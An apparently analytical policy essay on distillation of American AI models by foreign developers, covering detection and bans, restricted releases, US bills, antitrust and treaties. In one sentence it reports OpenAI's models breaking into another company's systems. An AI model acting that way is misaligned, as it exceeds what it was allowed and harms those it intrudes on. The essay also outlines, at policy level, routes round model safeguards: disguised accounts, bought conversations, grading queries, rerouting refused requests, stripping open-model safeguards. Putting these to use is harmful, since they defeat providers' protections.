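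Bans can still work if they come quickly enough. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some less than two hours after they began. If every account in the example lasted two hours, a distiller would need 42,000 accounts a day to keep up 3 million exchanges. It could send more exchanges through each account, but that would make the accounts easier to spot.

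Anthropic estimates that its new safeguards cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%, which is the best evidence that refusing access can work. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the measure as "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", so the estimate doesn't show how many ordinary answers they still collect. The estimate can also only include extraction that Anthropic knows about. If some distillers have found a method that Anthropic can't detect, the measured amount would fall without any real improvement.

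In an experiment by Anthropic, a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, according to 许. The 8.6-point difference is a good reason to protect the reasoning, but a distiller who gets only summaries can still train a model that programs well. Without the student's score before training, it is hard to say how much of that ability came from Claude.

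### Models the public can't use

Providers can avoid much of the work of detecting and refusing distillers by not offering a model to the public. Anthropic says that every distillation campaign in its September report targeted generally available models, and that it saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use.

A small group of approved customers is much easier to check, which is one reason to expect restricted access to work. If a provider has 500 customers, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate will wrongly flag about five of them, and staff can contact each one. Distillers also have no crowd of unrelated accounts to hide among, and a banned customer can't return the next day under another name if the provider must approve each new customer.

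But the lack of attempts is weaker evidence than it may seem. Distillers may have ignored the Mythos models because they could get enough from Claude Opus. Anthropic might not recognize an attempt if an approved customer secretly saved the answers and passed them on, or if a thief used an approved customer's login. A rival that could no longer learn from any good public model would have a stronger reason to try these methods.

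Restricting access to a model also doesn't contain all its abilities if the company uses it to train other models that it sells. Distillers can then learn some of those abilities from the models on sale.

The main objection to restricted release is the lost revenue. 许 reports that Anthropic has given up "meaningful" revenue, involving trillions of tokens, just by refusing distillers. A company that withholds a model from the public also loses most of what honest customers would have paid. It needs that money to train the next model, so a long restriction could slow its research and shorten the lead it was trying to protect.

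Refusing access also deprives the public of useful work. Anthropic describes research on venoms and toxins that could lead to painkillers or to weapons, and says that software can't reliably identify a researcher's intentions. It concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. That is reasonable for a narrow and dangerous subject, but it would be much harder to justify for ordinary programming, one of the main things customers pay for. Any approval process will also tend to favour large institutions over small companies and independent researchers who have trouble proving who they are.

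A less drastic option is for a company to offer a model only through its own products, so that other businesses can't send it requests through an API and the company decides what the product shows. How much this helps depends on the product. A drug-discovery service that returns a few promising molecules gives a student model very little to imitate, but a coding assistant has to show its code and often the steps it took. The US agencies list Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, among the sources that MiniMax distilled. Distillers also buy subscriptions in bulk, so restricting a model to an app that anyone can subscribe to wouldn't keep them out.

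### Distillers who move to another model

Zhipu kept using American models to learn hacking after it turned from Claude Fable 5 to models it considered less protected. Before releasing GLM 5.3, it had built a set of security problems from public lists of software flaws. It then collected solutions from another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

The case shows that safeguards can influence which model a distiller chooses. It doesn't show that Fable is protected against distillation in general, because the safeguards that frustrated Zhipu were meant to block help with hacking and wouldn't stop somebody from collecting Fable's answers about accounting software. The US agencies believe Moonshot did collect data from Fable.

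Zhipu may have lost little if the other company's model was nearly as good as Fable at finding security flaws, but moving distillers to a much weaker model is a gain. A researcher outside the United States studying dangerous forms of bird flu used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two older or smaller models, because Anthropic's safeguards block such work on its stronger models. Anthropic judges that the researcher got mostly clerical help.

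The platform for life scientists had an easier workaround. If Claude would refuse a request, the platform automatically sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic can't prevent that by improving Claude's safeguards, and the competitor has little financial reason to stop it, since distillers and resellers are paying customers too.

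## What a security regime would have to cover

If one company turns distillers away and another keeps selling to them, the first company loses money and protects little. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic made this point in October when it asked other American providers and cloud platforms to adopt defences like its own. Government rules could bind all of them. The rules could cover only the stored weights files, the files and the serving interface, or both plus limits on which models a company may release and to whom.

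### Three possible scopes

Rules for stored files are the easiest to write and enforce because they concern a limited number of servers and the staff who can reach them, and customers hardly notice them. Congress has begun by directing the head of the NSA, in the annual defence act for 2026, to develop guidance on protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage by hostile states, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress. RAND's five security levels show what stricter rules could require.

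A security regime that also covers the interface has to cover every customer. It must set rules for who may open an account, what a provider should do when it suspects distillation, and how to punish the distiller. Most of what the US government did about distillation in 2026 concerns these questions.

Two proposals in Congress would also cover the decision to release a model. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July, members of the House unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Distillation wasn't the reason for either proposal, but blocking a model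 or shutting it down would also keep rivals from distilling it, because they would be unable to query it.

| How the ability gets out | Control that reaches it | Narrowest scope with that control | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder steals the weights file | Isolated storage, encryption, limits on how fast data can leave | Files only | Attackers stronger than the defence was built for |
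| An insider copies the file | Software that stops even authorized staff from copying it | Files only | Training methods that the insider remembers |
| A rival queries the model through disguised accounts | Hidden reasoning, detection, identity checks, penalties | Files and interface | Ordinary answers from accounts that nobody suspects |
| A rival buys other customers' conversations | Contracts that forbid apps and resellers to sell them | Files and interface | Conversations already sold |
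| A rival has the model grade its student's work | Detection of bulk grading, identity checks | Files and interface | Grades from an open model or the rival's own |
| A rival learns a dangerous ability from a model on public sale | Access for approved customers only | Files, interface and release | The same ability in another company's model |

Using a teacher model to grade a student model's outputs is particularly hard to control. Hiding the teacher's reasoning does little to prevent it, because the student can be trained on the grade alone, which may be a single number. Making the grades less precise would also make them less useful to honest developers who use models to check work, so the provider has to know who its customers are.

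Limits on release have a different weakness, which is that another developer can release a model with similar abilities. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Five months later, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, according to a November report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote with the House's China committee. Anyone can download Zhipu's model, and the committee estimates that removing its safeguards would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

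Anthropic saw no attempts to distil the Mythos models, so Zhipu probably developed the capability through its own research, commercially available models, or both. Restricting Mythos may have delayed Zhipu, but restricting one company's models can't contain a capability for long if competitors sell similar ones.

### The White House memorandum and the agencies' advice

The executive branch has so far offered companies help and threatened distillers with unspecified penalties. On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios signed the memorandum NSTM-4. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it commits the administration to share information with AI companies about who is distilling and how, help them coordinate with each other, and develop best practices with them. The administration also promised to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign distillers accountable. The next day,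 the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

The same memorandum contains the admission, reported by Defense One, that distilled models lack the original's full performance. This is a good reason to protect the weight files first, since a thief who takes them gets the model's full performance. The interface still needs protection, because a distilled copy that writes worse essays but hacks as well as the original is just as dangerous to a bank.

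*AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from IAPS, a think tank that wants a stronger response, identifies three omissions in NSTM-4. NSTM-4 doesn't connect distillation with chip controls, although a distiller needs chips to train on the outputs it collects. It also doesn't address Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries, or specify which legal powers the government would use against distillers.

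In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies take three steps:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, and act on them.
2. Subtly alter the responses that suspected distillers receive.
3. Share intelligence across AI developers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access.

Large providers already do much of the detection. Altering responses is the most doubtful of the three measures because it can harm customers suspected by mistake. The agencies also report that Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of what they collect, which help them notice altered responses. The advice to share intelligence is sound, but competition law is an obstacle.

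### Antitrust and the exchange of warnings

Competitors who exchange information can end up fixing prices or shutting out a rival, so their contacts draw antitrust scrutiny. Warning a competitor about a fraudulent network harms no honest customer, but two companies that agree not to serve a certain startup may be breaking the law. The distinction matters because a startup that trains its own models can look like a distiller and is also a possible competitor.

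According to Just Security, narrow exchanges about fraudulent accounts and attackers' techniques would probably be lawful. But courts judge such exchanges case by case, and cautious company lawyers hold back without clearer guidance. Bloomberg reported in April that AI companies were sharing little about distillation for this reason, even though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

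The government has addressed antitrust concerns about information sharing before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law shouldn't be a "roadblock" to sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress wrote a similar protection into law the next year. The Law Reform Institute, where Just Security's contributor works, has asked the two agencies for a statement on distillation.

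IAPS is more cautious. It wants the government to investigate which laws, including privacy law, stand in the way before Congress grants any exemption. That order seems right, because the companies that would benefit already have terms that forbid customers to build competing models.

### Two bills with penalties

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the House. Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim followed with the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act. Both would have the government identify the foreign companies that extract abilities from closed American models, along with the resellers that help them, and publish a list of the attackers. The bills differ mainly in their penalties.

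| | House bill | Senate bill (BLADE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 15 April 2026 | 5 August 2026 |
| First assessment | Within 180 days of becoming law | Within 180 days of becoming law |
| Public list of attackers | Yes | Yes |
| Entity List | A committee of officials votes on each company | The government must add every company it identifies |
| Freezing of property | The President may order it | The President must order it |
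| Waiver | Not needed, since sanctions are optional | The President may waive penalties if he explains why to Congress |

Americans need a licence to export certain goods to the foreign organizations on the Entity List. Freezing a company's property also bars Americans from doing business that involves that property.

As introduced, the House bill requires a vote only on companies that distil after the first assessment. Alibaba or Moonshot could avoid the vote by stopping, though the President could still freeze their property for past distillation. The Senate bill makes no such allowance for companies that stop.

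Just Security prefers optional sanctions because the President can offer not to sanction a company that proves it has stopped. A mandatory penalty would leave less to bargain with. But it also acknowledges a long record of weak American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property. In PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that President Trump may not want to upset Xi Jinping. The Senate's design handles this problem better because it allows a bargain but makes the President justify it to Congress.

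The Entity List may not deter distillers much. Zhipu has been on it since January 2025 and still collected data from American models in 2026. The list restricts what a company can buy from America, but a distiller needs only somebody else's account. Freezing a company's property would hurt it more, but would also hurt American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Neither penalty would easily reach other Chinese developers who pick up the copied abilities from published models.

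The assessment might be the most useful part of either bill. Just Security notes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular company. Government findings on each company would add to the providers' own counts, and could show whether the agencies are right to call distillation the core of Chinese AI development. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimates that the work would cost about $35 million through 2031 under the House bill.

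The definition of an attack is the weakest part of both. It covers evading a provider's controls and using false credentials, but also merely breaking terms that forbid training on the model's outputs. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that these terms are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. A provider could change who is liable to federal sanctions by editing its website. Maldonado would instead require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

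The definition may also be too narrow. The House bill refers to "querying", but a company that buys saved conversations makes no queries. The Senate bill uses the broader term "extraction", but it's unclear whether a buyer who never accepted the provider's terms can violate them. The bills may not cover the data vendor either, since both define a reseller as someone who provides access to accounts.

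The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its bill 43–0 a week after its introduction, but progress has since been slower. Huizenga also proposed adding the bill to the 2027 defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had only got through committee. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass Huizenga's proposal on 15 November. The BLADE Act went to the Senate Banking Committee in August.

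### Voluntary standards and limits on government purchases

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a milder bill without sanctions, would have NIST develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary collaboration on open models. The definition would be useful whatever Congress decides about penalties.

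Other proposals would restrict the use of finished models. Zhou describes a provision in the Senate's defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The ban would also cover models substantially derived from theirs, including by distillation, so it might apply to some American models. According to Lambert, Nvidia trained its Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese models, and the Pentagon would have to decide whether they are "substantially derived" from those of a listed developer.

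### What other states might agree to

In the 1990s the United States paid for better fences, alarms and inventory records at Russian nuclear sites. Uranium stolen there could have ended up in a bomb used against either country, so both governments wanted to prevent theft.

Companies in a treaty partner's own country may be the ones extracting capabilities from model outputs, and China's government defends distillation as a normal technique. Under a treaty against distillation, China would give up something useful in return for protection that many of its developers hardly need, because they publish their weights anyway.

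America's allies have reasons to hesitate too. Both bills protect only American-owned models, so a French developer of a closed model would get no protection. Both also apply to any foreign company that breaks a provider's terms. A Japanese startup that trained on Claude's answers under its own name could end up on the public list, while an American startup that did the same could not. Elon Musk's xAI, which by his own account partly distilled OpenAI's technology, would be exempt. Maldonado wants Britain, Japan, Canada and France to adopt common norms with the United States against state-backed model theft. Those governments could reasonably ask that their own companies get the same protection first.

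An agreement limited to stolen weights has better prospects. Beijing's defence of distillation doesn't extend to breaking into a company's servers, so China could accept a ban on theft without conceding anything about outputs. But in 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, and American officials later accused China of breaking that promise. A promise about weights would be just as hard to check, because no material balance would show a theft.

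China may come to want such a ban more. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If Chinese developers keep more of their weights secret, they will have more to lose from theft. Until then, the two governments might at least promise to prosecute criminals who steal weights, refuse to host stolen files and warn the weights' owners. Such a promise comes closest to nuclear cooperation, since neither country gains if a criminal group gets the model.

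A security regime could also target resellers who use stolen logins and payment cards. This fraud is a crime almost everywhere, so governments could act against it without agreeing about distillation. The Chinese government has its own reason to dislike relayed queries, which brought sensitive Chinese data to an American company.

But some of these resellers also serve ordinary Chinese users who can't buy Claude directly, and one of them belonged to MiniMax. The two countries would also disagree about whom to shut down, because both American bills exempt services that help people in China reach the open internet, which the Chinese government blocks.

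Countries such as Singapore and Japan, where most of the accounts in one Moonshot operation appeared to be, are more promising partners. Their governments could find out who owns the local companies that buy access in bulk, which an American provider can't easily do from documents alone.

Limits on publishing dangerous models would avoid the argument about distillation, because they would apply regardless of how a model gained its abilities. Two governments could agree that their developers won't publish the weights of models that test above a set level of skill in hacking or biology. Both would benefit, since criminals can use a published model against any country. In late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House committee, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China that ran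 on a DeepSeek model. Such a tool could also be used against Chinese banks.

Such an agreement would also be fairly easy to verify, because anyone can download a published model and test it, whereas a company can hide both theft and distillation. The main obstacle is that China would give up more. Its State Council wants an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", while the leading American developers already keep their best models closed. China would probably want something in return, such as easier access to chips, which Washington is reluctant to give.

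### What the partners would reveal

Partners in nuclear security can share designs for fences and alarms fairly safely, because a thief who knows about a fence still has to get over it. But many defences against distillation work only while the distiller doesn't understand them.

Suppose a company in the partner country controls 3,500 disguised accounts, and an American provider has detected 1,200 of them. If the provider gives the partner government a list of the 1,200 and the company obtains it, the company learns that its other 2,300 accounts look safe. It can also compare the two groups to find out how the provider detected the 1,200. The provider would reveal less by naming a reseller after closing that reseller's accounts, since the company would notice the closures anyway.

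The partner would have something to lose as well. To prove that one of its companies hadn't distilled a model, it would have to let outsiders examine the company's training data. That would reveal the company's methods to a government with close ties to its competitors.

File security is easier to discuss. RAND published its list of attacks and defences without describing any one company's servers. Two governments could likewise agree on standards for isolated networks or hardware while keeping the details of each site secret.

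### Whether to include the interface

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the House bill, argues that rules on distillation would close a loophole in chip controls. A regime that covered only weight files would also ignore distillation, the leak with far more public evidence. Companies can ban accounts, but only a government can impose sanctions or ask another country to investigate a reseller. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told CyberScoop that a rival can stay 6 to 12 months behind for 5% to 10% of the spending. Those figures are Harrigan's own estimate, but if they are roughly right, the incentive to distil is very strong.

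The argument against such rules is their effect on everyone else. Cloud providers would have to screen customers for links to listed companies, and industry groups have already complained about the burden. More customers would have to prove who they are. Small companies may not be able to afford the paperwork, and people with good reasons to be anonymous would lose their anonymity.

Governments would also get drawn into commercial disputes. An American provider that accuses a foreign competitor of distillation may be right, but it also gains if the competitor loses access to the American market. The government would often depend on the provider's own logs for evidence. Both bills forbid the government to publish a provider's confidential information without permission, so a company on the public list might never see the evidence against it. Maldonado wants a public summary of the evidence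 for each listing. That would be fairer, but every detail in the summary would help the next distiller avoid detection.

Zhou reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that companies' own defences reduce the need for the government to step in. Anthropic's reported results for its new safeguards support this view in its own case, but not in the case of a provider that has weaker defences and welcomes the revenue.

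Narrower rules would avoid much of the burden. If sanctions required proof of account fraud, an honest customer who broke a contract would face a lawsuit at most. If the law required strict identity checks only for dangerous abilities, most people could keep using AI models as they do now. Separate rules for weight files would also help, because governments that can't agree about distillation could still agree to punish the theft of weights.
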